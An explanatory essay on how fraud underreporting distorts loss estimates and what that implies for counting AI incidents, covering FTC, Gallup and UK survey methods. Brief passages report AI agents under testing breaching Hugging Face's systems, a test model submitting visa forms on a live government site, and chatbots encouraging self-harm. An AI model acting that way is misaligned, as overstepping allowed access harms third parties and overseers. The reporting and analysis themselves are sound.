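# What Fraud Underreporting Teaches About AI Incident Reporting

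## How harm becomes a number in a database

US consumers reported $15.9 billion of fraud losses for 2025 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, gives this figure and calls reported losses "just a fraction" of the real ones. Gallup's survey *United States of Scams* (2026) put losses in 2025 near $68 billion. Much of the gap is probably due to underreporting, the difference between the harm people suffer and the harm that reaches an official record, though the two figures also cover somewhat different things.

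Governments and researchers have begun to count harm from artificial intelligence (AI) much as fraud is counted, by collecting reports and adding them up. The reports describe, for example, chatbots that gave dangerous advice or software agents that broke into another company's computers. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Like fraud totals, these totals depend on who noticed an event, whether they reported it, and to whom.

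### Four ways of counting

Complaint data are reports that victims or others choose to send to an agency. The FTC stores its complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which took in 3 million fraud reports in 2025. Nearly 180 other organisations also contribute reports, including state attorneys general and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, points out that FBI and FTC figures overlap, because the FBI collects reports of internet crime and the FTC collects reports of consumer scams more broadly. People complain because they want their money back or want someone to stop the scammer. The FTC uses the reports as leads to build cases and shares them with more than 2,000 US law enforcers. Consumer Sentinel is far more a tool for finding cases than for measuring fraud, and the FTC's *2020 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2021)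 warns that the reports are unverified and do not come from a survey.

In a victim survey, a pollster contacts a sample of the general population and asks whether they were harmed, even if they never reported it. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults this way in January and February 2026. Respondents didn't have to find a form or choose an agency, and their answers were confidential. Surveys also miss some fraud. Gallup notes that its total leaves out scams that respondents had forgotten or preferred not to mention, and people can't tell a pollster about a fraud they never noticed.

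The best-known AI incident databases consist mostly of news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, whose editors turn them into records, while the OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. The people who supply the entries are rarely the people who were harmed, and they do it to build a public record that others can learn from. The databases usually miss what the press misses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and of what companies disclose to investors, reports that they also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

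The definitions differ too. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes both alleged harm and near harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls actual harm an incident and potential harm a hazard. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. That event qualifies for the AI Incident Database but adds nothing to Gallup's estimate of losses, because no money moved.

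A mandatory report is one that the law requires a company to make, usually within a deadline and for events above a threshold of severity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main AI examples, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and finds that these laws define narrow categories of serious event but leave the general term "incident" undefined. Some of the duties have not yet begun. In June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone the AI Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

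### From harm to reports

Suppose a regulator receives twice as many reports about an AI product this year as last. It is tempting to conclude that the product has become more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why the count alone cannot support that: it mixes how much people use the system, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. As a formula:

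**reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Exposure multiplied by harm per exposure gives the number of real incidents. The reporting rate is the share of those incidents that reach a given recipient as a report, so multiplying incidents by the reporting rate gives the number of reports. This formula is true by definition if each report corresponds to a different real incident, but in practice some reports are duplicates or false alarms.

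Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. In year one, people use an AI product 100,000 times, it does harm 10 times in every 10,000 uses, and one incident in ten reaches the regulator. The regulator gets 10 reports. In year two it gets 20. Here are three different second years, any of which would produce that figure:

| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Real incidents | Reporting rate to the regulator | Reports |
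|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Year two, if use spreads | 400,000 | 5 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year two, if reporting improves | 100,000 | 5 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Year two, if the product gets worse | 100,000 | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

The regulator sees 20 reports in each of these three cases. If use spreads, the product is twice as safe per use but hurts twice as many people. If reporting improves, the product is safer on every measure and only the number of reports has grown. If the product gets worse, the regulator should probably intervene at once. This is why Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

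The number of harmful chatbot conversations may have risen between 2024 and 2025 even as their share fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with AI systems in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the system encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. By their estimates, all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the harmful ones rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60 percent to about a third.

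The estimates are rough. They rest largely on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, which the team stretched to cover every other chatbot, and the team's own uncertainty calculation gave only a 59 percent weight to the reading that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell. But compare them with what the AI Incident Database held. There the team found two individual cases of suicide for 2024, and six of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025. Someone who had only those records might well have decided that chatbots had become three times as dangerous. (The comparison is a little unfair to the database, whose contributors look for people who came to harm and would have no way of knowing about most bad replies.)

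There is little reason to assume that the reporting rate holds steady from year to year, so growth in reports may not track growth in total harm. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026) cites consumer watchdogs who think people have become more willing to report fraud losses, which would raise complaint totals even if the number of scams stayed the same. The FTC attributes the long rise in reported losses largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Both could be right. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing pressures: public attention to AI brings more incidents into the news, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. The paper suggests, as a suspicion rather than a measured result, that the second is much stronger.

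The reporting rate also depends on who receives the report. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 55 percent of scams to a bank or other financial institution, and 13 percent to the FTC or federal law enforcement. A reporting rate for fraud is therefore only meaningful if it specifies the recipient. The same is true for AI incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, another AI company. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities, while officials in California said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

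A reporting rate can count people or money. Suppose ten people fall for a scam. Nine lose $100 each and tell nobody, and the tenth loses $9,100 and reports it to the FTC. The reporting rate to the FTC is 10 percent, but the loss-weighted reporting rate, the share of all money lost that appears in reports, is 91 percent. Analysts usually estimate the true total by applying a multiplier, which is one divided by an assumed reporting rate. A multiplier of ten gives the correct number of victims, but applying it to the reported dollars gives a total loss of $91,000, when the ten people actually lost $10,000.

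### Victims, intermediaries and the companies responsible

Behind every reporting rate are people deciding whether to speak up, and they want different things.

Victims want redress. They know what they lost, but often not what caused it. In Gallup's survey, victims said that 12 percent of scams involved AI or a deepfake, but Gallup cautions that victims may find the use of AI hard to detect. Someone turned down for a loan by an algorithm may know even less, since a refusal looks the same whether a person or an algorithm made it. Yet Sidhu and colleagues point out that when an incident's effects are spread thinly over many people, the companies that build and run the system may be unable to detect it, and only the people affected can reveal it.

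An intermediary is an organisation that hears of harm because it handled the transaction or service, such as a bank, a payment app, a platform, or a business that deploys an AI system somebody else built. Unlike a single victim, an intermediary sees many cases, and it holds the records. Some intermediaries report what they see. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union together sent 60,000 reports directly to the FTC in 2025, equivalent to about 2 percent of the year's fraud reports. But an intermediary may have reasons not to report, since it has customers to keep and sometimes a liability to avoid. The FTC accused the payment processor Paddle of giving alleged tech-support scammers access to the US payment system, and Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle. A firm in that position would implicate itself by reporting the payments it handled.

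The company whose system caused the harm may be the first to know about it, and is occasionally the only one that knows. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice copy of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. It is hard to see who else would have, since the department processed none of the applications, so there was no applicant to complain, and nothing about a half-finished form shows that a machine filled it in.

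Such a company also has the most to lose by reporting an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, lists fear of exposing intellectual property as one cause of under-reporting. It cites European aviation as a counterexample, because the rules there require reporting without punishing the people who report.

Companies may also fail to report incidents because they haven't detected them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the OpenAI breach, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Companies' monitoring is also patchy. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

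Journalists, researchers and government testers also report incidents. They find some themselves, but presumably they more often pass on what a victim, an intermediary or the company told them, so their reports lack whatever those sources left out.

### Why compare AI with fraud

Anyone interpreting incident data has to ask what makes people and companies report, which incidents get reported as a result, and what a regulator who sees only the reports can infer about the rest. Fraud researchers have studied these questions for much longer than AI researchers have, and fraud resembles AI harm in some useful respects.

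Fraud is common enough to study. Gallup's survey suggests that scammers took money from about 6 percent of US adults, or 15 million people, in 2025. Victims often don't know that they have been defrauded. One woman Gallup interviewed had posted that her cats were missing. She then got a call from someone claiming to be from a sheriff's department, who transferred her to a fake veterinary clinic that asked for about $780 for surgery. She was still waiting for news when her husband called the real police, who told him it was a scam. Fraud is also embarrassing, and Gallup suspects that some victims don't tell even their families. A user who took bad advice from a chatbot may be similarly embarrassed.

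Researchers can measure fraud using complaints, surveys of the general public, and the customer records of fraudulent businesses that the FTC has taken to court. These sources are independent, so researchers can check them against one another. AI incident data mostly lack other sources to check them against. For harms too private or too diffuse for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues conclude that regulators will need surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems.

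Fraud data provides a good deal of evidence about victims and some about banks, but almost none about how a company decides whether to disclose harm done by its own product, because swindlers do not report themselves. Aviation is a better guide to that decision, which airlines and manufacturers have to make routinely.

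## What victims say about reporting fraud

The FTC collects complaints, and it also sponsored surveys of the public about fraud in 2005, 2011 and 2017. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) pooled the three surveys to see whom victims had told. Anderson explained in another report that one aim of the FTC's survey work was to check whether the complaints in Consumer Sentinel are representative of the fraud people experience.

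### Whom victims tell

In about 45 percent of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends. The most common choice was the seller or manufacturer, to whom 30 percent of victims complained. Complaints to the seller probably went no further, since a fraudulent seller has no reason to pass them on. About 12 percent of victims complained to a credit card company, bank or other payment provider, and just over 2 percent to a Better Business Bureau, one of the private non-profits that handle complaints about American businesses. Fewer than 3 percent complained to government, and about half of those went to the local police or a local consumer agency. Government bodies and Better Business Bureaus together heard from 4.8 percent of victims.

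How often people complained depended heavily on the type of fraud. Of those who were charged for something they had never agreed to buy, 61 percent complained to someone, as did 58 percent of those who paid for something that never arrived. The figure was below 20 percent for both fraudulent credit card insurance and fraudulent computer repairs. About 20 percent of debt-relief fraud victims complained to government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1 percent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

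Suppose 10,000 people fall for each of those last two frauds. The authorities and the bureaus would hear from about 2,000 victims of debt-relief fraud and fewer than 100 victims of weight-loss fraud. An official who relied on complaints would conclude that debt-relief fraud was at least twenty times as common, even though the two were equally common.

This is probably partly because some frauds are much easier to recognise than others. People can see an unexpected charge on a statement or notice that a parcel never arrived, but someone who takes useless diet pills and loses no weight may think they didn't follow the diet. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is more like the pills, because the person may not realise that the advice was at fault.

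Newer surveys have found much more reporting. Gallup surveyed 5,173 people from a panel that it recruits at random. Of these, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025, and Gallup asked them about the household's most costly one. Victims had reported 79 percent of these scams to at least one organisation. They reported 55 percent to a bank, 25 percent to a payment app, 18 percent to state or local law enforcement, and 13 percent to federal authorities. The federal figure includes 10 percent reported to the FTC and 7 percent reported to federal law enforcement, with some reported to both. JPMorganChase, Meta and other companies with an interest in the subject helped pay for the survey.

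Other pollsters have asked similar questions. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of 1,133 US adults, 45 percent of people who had fallen for a scam said they told the online platform where the scammer had contacted them, and a larger share said they told their bank or card company. For the Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025) surveyed 9,397 adults and asked those who had lost money whether they had told law enforcement. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked about financial fraud in 2017. In Britain, the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covered 506 victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a payment.

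| Survey | Victims it covers | Told a bank or payment provider | Told police or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | US consumer fraud, surveys of 2005, 2011 and 2017 | 12% | under 3% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | US financial fraud, 2017 | 31% | 14% (police) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults who ever lost money to an online scam or attack | not available | 26% (law enforcement) |
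| AP-NORC | US adults who ever fell for a scam | 58% | 28% (state or local), 15% (federal law enforcement) |
| Gallup | Costliest scam in a US household, 2025 | 55% (financial institution) | 18% (state or local), 13% (FTC or federal law enforcement) |
| Payment Systems Regulator | UK APP fraud since November 2024 | 56% | 11% (police) |

The later surveys in the table measured different things from the earlier ones, so their higher rates don't show that Americans have become several times more willing to go to the authorities. Anderson found almost no change in overall complaint rates between 2005 and 2017. Gallup asked only about each household's costliest scam, which is the one people are most likely to report. The Pew and AP-NORC questions covered a whole lifetime, so someone who lost money three times and went to the police once could count as having reported. The FTC surveys included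 purchases, such as the weight-loss products, that the buyer may never have thought of as a scam, whereas everyone in Gallup's 472 cases knew they had been deceived.

The surveys agree much more on whom victims tell most often. At least twice as many victims told a bank or payment provider as told the police or any one level of government, in every survey that covered both.

### A check from England and Wales

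The Crime Survey for England and Wales is a large, face-to-face victim survey covering crimes of the past year. *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a news report on the results for the year to March 2025, puts the rate of reporting to the police or Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre, at one in eight (12.5 percent). This is close to Gallup's 13 percent for reporting to US federal bodies, although the survey includes much card fraud that Gallup left out.

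In October 2026 the Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June. Over the same year Report Fraud, the service that replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, received 348,944 reports directly, or about one for every 13 frauds. That ratio is only a rough guide to the reporting rate, because counts of reports can include businesses and tourists, whom the survey behind the estimate leaves out.

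The British figures also give some reason to doubt what victims tell pollsters. If victims had reported one in eight of the 4.2 million frauds in the survey for the year to March 2025, there would have been about 525,000 reports. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences that year, according to the Office for National Statistics. The periods don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

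Some of the missing reports may have been made to the police but never to Action Fraud. The research firm Ipsos interviewed 56 victims of fraud and cyber crime for the Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025). Several who had contacted the police said that officers only referred them to Action Fraud, and they tended to feel let down. A victim who gave up at that point could truthfully tell a survey that they had reported the fraud, though Action Fraud would have no record of it. Other respondents may misremember, or may claim to have reported the fraud because doing so sounds responsible. American surveys could overstate reporting for the same reasons.

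The number of fraud reports from banks can change for reasons that have little to do with victims. UK Finance, the banking trade body, sent about 1 million reports to Report Fraud in the year to June 2026, 79 percent more than the year before, mainly because it was working more closely with its members. The survey's estimate of fraud rose by 11 percent. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* describes a similar jump in reports between 2022 and 2024, which followed a drive by UK Finance to share more intelligence, and calls a matching rise in fraud unlikely.

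### Bigger losses, more reports

Victims are more likely to report fraud when they have lost more money. In Gallup's survey, the share of scams they reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement was 3 percent for losses under $125, 11 percent for losses of $125 to $1,999, and 20 percent for losses of $2,000 or more.

These groups are small. Half of the losses fell between $125 and $2,000, so probably about 120 cases were below $125, and the 3 percent may represent three or four people. The true figure could easily be twice as high. But the difference between 3 and 20 percent is too large to be due to chance, and the Pew survey shows the same pattern. In that survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked people how badly the loss had hurt their finances. Among those hurt a great deal or a fair amount, 42 percent told law enforcement, compared with 24 percent of those hurt to some extent and 16 percent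 of those hurt little or not at all.

The Pew measure may be closer to how victims think. In the Home Office interviews, victims judged whether a loss was worth reporting by their own circumstances rather than by the sum. If two people each lose $400 to the same scammer, one may report it and the other may not, depending on whether the money was for rent.

Because of this gradient, official records should contain a larger share of the money lost than of the victims. They also give a misleading picture of the typical scam, which is small. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500. Even among victims who lost $2,000 or more, four out of five told neither the FTC nor federal law enforcement.

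### Why victims stay silent

Where the victim had told no organisation at all, Gallup asked why. In 75 percent of these cases the victim didn't think that reporting would help to get the money back, and in 64 percent they didn't think it would help to stop future scams. In 58 percent they were unsure where to report. (Respondents could give more than one reason.)

Many people who have not lost money are also unsure where to report fraud. Gallup found that 65 percent of all US adults would not know where to report a $5,000 loss. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that 55 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll were very or extremely confident that they would know how to report a scam to a bank or card company, but only about a quarter were as confident about law enforcement.

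Only about 100 of the 472 cases in Gallup's survey went wholly unreported, so the margin of error on the percentage for each reason is probably around 11 points. There is little doubt that all three reasons are common, but the survey can't reliably rank them. Some answers are also second-hand, because in roughly four in ten cases the victim was another member of the household and the respondent was describing that person's motives.

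A bigger difficulty in explaining why federal agencies receive so few reports is that Gallup asked for reasons only when victims had told nobody about the scam. Out of every 100 scams in the survey, victims did not report 87 to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They told nobody about 21 of those 87, and told a bank, an app, the local police or somebody else about the other 66. Gallup's reasons therefore cover only about a quarter of the scams that victims did not report to federal agencies.

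British research gives more detail about people who report to one organisation but not another. Most of the victims in the Home Office interviews had reported to someone, typically whoever seemed most likely to return their money. Many did not believe that the police or Action Fraud could do that. One said they had gone to neither because they were "just more concerned about getting the money back". Many had never heard of Action Fraud. Some assumed that their bank would pass the report on to the authorities, but UK Finance shared only some of its members' reports at the time. The consumer group Which? surveyed 1,000 people who had lost money to fraud and likewise found that many did not know they could report to Action Fraud, the receiving bank or the website that had hosted the scam.

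### Reporting in the hope of getting something back

The simplest explanation for most of these findings is that people report where they expect to get something back, usually money. When the Payment Systems Regulator asked British victims what had mattered most to them afterwards, 68 percent chose getting their money back, 9 percent seeing the fraudster in jail, and 6 percent a police investigation.

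Banks can often refund victims' losses. The Office for National Statistics estimates that victims lost money in about 3.2 million frauds in the year to December 2025 and got all of it back in 2.4 million of them. Refunds were much more common for fraud on bank and card accounts than for fraud in which the victim pays a dishonest seller.

A refund may also remove a victim's reason to tell anyone else. In the regulator's survey, 51 percent of victims agreed that they would consider the fraud resolved once they had all their money back. If the bank refunds the victim but doesn't share what it knows, the authorities may miss the case while the fraudster is still at work.

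The same idea fits Anderson's results. A seller can send a missing item or refund the price, and 43 percent of people whose purchase never arrived complained to the seller or manufacturer. Only 6 percent of those who had paid for a fraudulent computer repair did. Other victims want something other than money. Of the British victims, 17 percent most wanted the advert or online content behind the fraud taken down. Only a platform can do that quickly, and 25 percent of the British victims had reported to one. In the Home Office interviews, victims who had gone to the police often spoke of justice, or of a duty to protect people more vulnerable than themselves.

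The British APP victims were more likely to recover money than the victims in Gallup's survey, but almost identical shares told their banks, at 55 and 56 percent. Gallup's victims recovered nothing in 66 percent of scams, while 39 percent of the British victims got nothing back. Expectations of a refund may affect reporting more than actual refunds do. Since October 2024, UK rules have required reimbursement for APP fraud in certain circumstances, but 71 percent of the British victims had not heard of the policy. People also call their bank to stop further payments, which is worth doing even if the first payment is lost.

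In Gallup's survey, 53 percent of victims who reported a scam were dissatisfied with the outcome, and 30 percent were satisfied. Of those who told a bank, 34 percent were satisfied, compared with 19 percent of those who told the FTC or federal law enforcement. But the federal figure is based on only 59 people, about a dozen of whom were satisfied, and Gallup advises caution. Low satisfaction also doesn't prove that the reports were useless, since a victim whose report helped the FTC win a case two years later may never find out.

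People harmed by an AI system can expect even less from an incident database, which can't give them a refund or investigate their case. If people treat AI harm as they treat fraud, most of those who complain will go to the company that runs the system, because it can refund a subscription or restore an account.

### How strong is the evidence for shame?

Many accounts of underreporting give shame a leading role. In the Police Foundation's *Victims of fraud in England suffer significant health challenges*, the foundation's director says that victims often feel gullible and partly responsible, and that this makes them reluctant to tell anyone. Rueda (2026), in *One-Third of Financial Fraud Victims Did Not Contact Law Enforcement*, cites embarrassment and shame, along with uncertainty about whom to contact, from a survey by the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards. (That survey is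 an odd one to rest much on. If only a third of victims didn't contact law enforcement, as many as two-thirds did, which is far more than in any of the surveys above.)

The fear of blame has some basis. PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price* cites a survey by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, in which a third of Americans agreed that victims bear much of the responsibility for being defrauded. Some victims also fear prosecution. One woman who took a fake job as a secret shopper told Gallup she was afraid of facing criminal charges for her own part in the scam.

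Few figures compare shame with other reasons for silence. The best come from the Payment Systems Regulator, which asked 109 victims why they had not tried to get their money back. The most common answer, given by 46 percent, was that they hadn't realised they could or thought the money was beyond recovery. 36 percent said the amount was too small, 32 percent thought the fraud was their own fault, 27 percent didn't know where to seek help and 26 percent felt embarrassed. Shame and self-blame therefore mattered to a sizeable minority, about as many as confusion did, but fewer than the sense that trying was futile. The question was about seeking a refund rather than reporting, though the two probably go together for most victims.

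Shame is also fairly uncommon among fraud victims. The Office for National Statistics found that victims felt shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13 percent of frauds in England and Wales. The share is probably higher for scams in the everyday sense, because in 79 percent of the frauds the victim had no contact with the offender, and few people feel ashamed that a stranger copied their card number.

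Victims' behaviour is perhaps better evidence than the reasons they give. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, 77 percent of victims told family and friends and only 14 percent told the police. Shame would probably stop people from telling their families before it stopped them from telling the police. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 66 of every 100 scams to someone but not to a federal agency. Shame is a hard way to explain this too, because these victims had already admitted to a bank or another organisation that a scammer had fooled them. People are also most likely to report larger losses, which are presumably more humiliating.

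For some victims in the Home Office interviews, however, shame outweighed any wish to report. It could also affect whom they told. One person who had lost £24,000 to an attractive stranger online looked for a lawyer because they couldn't face talking to anybody they knew. A few others went to the police out of guilt, because they felt they had to do something to repair the damage. Only 8 of the 56 people interviewed had not reported at all, so the study shows that these reactions exist but not how common they are.

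Surveys may well underestimate shame. A victim too embarrassed to tell the bank may not tell a pollster either, and one who does answer may find it easier to call reporting pointless than to admit feeling stupid. Some of the 75 percent who told Gallup that reporting wouldn't recover the money may have reached that view only after deciding to keep quiet. But confusion about where to report is harder to dismiss as an excuse, because people with nothing to be embarrassed about are confused too.

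## Why survey totals and complaint totals disagree

Published estimates of Americans' annual fraud losses range from $3.2 billion to $195.9 billion. The low figure comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey that Morgan (2021) reported in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*. The high figure is the top of a range in the FTC's 2025 report to Congress on older consumers. Gallup's survey estimate falls between them, as do two totals that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, calculated for *The Scam Economy* (2026) from losses reported to the FBI's IC3.

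| Source | Year | Losses | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | 2024 | $12.5 billion | Consumer fraud | Adds up reported losses |
| FTC complaints | 2025 | $15.9 billion | Consumer fraud | Adds up reported losses |
| FTC, adjusted | 2024 | $31.3 to $195.9 billion | Consumer fraud | Divides reported losses by assumed reporting rates |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2024 | $119 billion | Online scams and other internet crime, including against businesses | Divides IC3 losses by 14% |
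| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $148.2 billion | As for 2024 | Multiplies IC3 losses by 7.1 |
| Gallup | 2025 | $68 billion | Scams that took money from US adults | Survey of 5,173 adults |
| Morgan | 2017 | $3.2 billion | Seven types of fraud against individuals | Survey of 51,200 adults |

Some of these figures differ because they cover different things. IC3's total for 2025 includes $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal tricks a company into paying the wrong account, and a survey of individuals would not include those losses. But coverage explains only a little of the difference, and a bigger reason is that the adjusted FTC figures and the Consumer Federation's totals are complaint data multiplied by a guess about how much goes unreported.

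### How the FTC builds its range

The FTC starts with the losses in its complaint database, which its latest report puts at $12.8 billion for 2024, and sorts them by size. It then takes a reporting rate for each size from a study that matched customer records from nine FTC cases against complaints. The study found that 2.0 percent of customers had complained in cases where the average loss was less than $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher.

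Dividing each band of reported losses by its reporting rate gives an estimate of the true losses in that band. The FTC does this twice, with different assumptions about the largest losses:

| Size of loss | Reported losses | Upper estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
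| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (100% reported) |
| Total | $12.8 billion | About $196 billion | $31.3 billion |

The two estimates differ only in how they treat losses of $10,000 or more. The upper estimate applies the 6.7 percent rate to such losses, although none of the nine cases had an average loss that high. About 90 percent of the $195.9 billion depends on that step. The lower estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, which is surely false. The FTC calls the result "very conservative".

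Only 13 percent of the people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, but they accounted for 93 percent of the money reported lost. So the FTC's evidence on how often people report losses comes almost entirely from smaller losses, which hardly affect the total.

The range for older adults, $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, comes from the same calculation. People aged 60 and over reported 43 percent of the money in the top band, compared with 22 percent in the bottom one, so their total is even more sensitive to the missing rate. About 27 percent of the reported losses did not include the victim's age, so the FTC assumes that these people were as old, on average, as others who lost similar amounts.

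A year earlier, the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2023–2024* (2024) put total losses for 2023 at either $23.7 billion or $158.3 billion. The higher figure was more than six times the lower in both years, so the estimate had not become much more precise. In written testimony to Congress in March 2026, however, FTC officials gave only the higher figure for 2024, saying that the cost "could be as high as" $195.9 billion.

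### Where the multiplier of 7.1 comes from

For 2025, the Consumer Federation of America multiplied the $20.877 billion of losses reported to IC3 by 7.1 to estimate total losses of $148.2 billion. The multiplier is about one divided by 14 percent, the share of fraud victims in the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey who told the police. Dividing the $16.6 billion reported to IC3 for 2024 by 0.14 gives $119 billion.

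However, the 14 percent is the rate of reporting to the police, while the losses in the calculation were reported to IC3. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023), a review of the fraud survey for the Bureau, found that only 1.9 percent of victims said they had told IC3. Using that rate in the Consumer Federation's formula would give losses of about $870 billion for 2024, which is hard to believe.

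The survey and the complaints also cover very different victims. Those in the Bureau's survey had lost $1,090 on average, and half had lost $200 or less. In 2024, IC3 complaints that included a loss averaged $64,782, and some came from businesses. Because people report larger losses more often, the survey's reporting rate is probably too low for victims like those in the IC3 data.

The Consumer Federation of America calls its $119 billion estimate a floor. It argues that its 14 percent reporting rate is cautious because other sources suggest lower rates, including a former IC3 director's estimate of 10 to 12 percent. A lower rate would give a higher total, but $119 billion is a floor only if the share of losses reported is the same as the share of victims who report. The federation acknowledges that people with larger losses may report more often, and says it used the rate for victims because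 no established national estimate of the difference exists.

### Multiplying victims and multiplying money

Suppose scammers defraud 100 people. Ninety lose $100 each, and 3 percent of them report it. The other ten lose $10,000 each, and 20 percent of them report it.

| | Victims | True losses | Expected reports | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $100 | 90 | $9,000 | 2.7 | $270 |
| Lost $10,000 | 10 | $100,000 | 2 | $20,000 |
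| Total | 100 | $109,000 | 4.7 | $20,270 |

The reporting rate is 4.7 percent, so an analyst who divided the $20,270 in reported losses by 0.047 would estimate total losses of about $431,000, about four times the actual $109,000. Dividing by the loss-weighted reporting rate gives the correct total. That rate is 18.6 percent, the share of the $109,000 that appears in reports.

There is a simple formula for the size of the error:

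**overestimate = average loss among those who report ÷ average loss among all victims**

In the example, people who report lost $4,313 on average, while all victims lost $1,090 on average, so the loss estimate is about four times too high. If people with small and large losses were equally likely to report, the two averages would match, and the multiplier would correctly estimate both the number of victims and the money lost.

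Sorting losses by size, as the FTC does, avoids the problem if the reporting rate for each size is right. In the example, $270 divided by 3 percent is $9,000, and $20,000 divided by 20 percent is $100,000, for a total of $109,000. An analyst who knew only the 3 percent rate and applied it to all the losses would get about $676,000. The FTC's upper estimate may contain this kind of error.

The Bureau's own survey shows how much this matters for the Consumer Federation's totals. In Morgan's figures, victims who told the police lost an average of $3,440 each, and those who didn't lost $700. Victims who told the police lost $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total. The loss-weighted reporting rate to the police was therefore about 45 percent, so the multiplier for losses is 2.2, not 7.1.

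That 45 percent is imprecise, because a few large losses have a big effect on both groups. Judging by the survey's standard errors, and treating the two groups as independent, the true share could be between about 27 and 62 percent. The multiplier would then be between 1.6 and 3.7, and the top of that range is about half of 7.1.

With a multiplier of 2.2, the Consumer Federation's totals would fall to about $37 billion for 2024 and $47 billion for 2025, less than a third of the published totals. These aren't good estimates either, since they still treat reports to IC3 as if they were reports to the police, but they rely on the same survey as the 14 percent figure.

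The Consumer Federation also checks its total against other sources, including a survey by IPX1031, a property-exchange company. In that survey, 30 percent of adults said they had been scammed in the past year, losing $1,600 on average. Across 267 million adults, that comes to $128 billion, close to the Consumer Federation's figure. But the Consumer Federation took its reporting rate from the Bureau's survey, which found that only 1.25 percent of adults had been defrauded. A survey that found 24 times as many victims is an odd way to confirm the result.

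As another check, applying the 14 percent rate to older adults' reported losses gives about $17 billion. That is within the FTC's range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, but the range is so wide that many estimates would fall inside it.

### Why surveys disagree with one another

Survey estimates of the share of adults defrauded in a year range from 1.25 to 50 percent. Underreporting to agencies can't explain this spread, because surveys count victims whether or not they complained to anyone.

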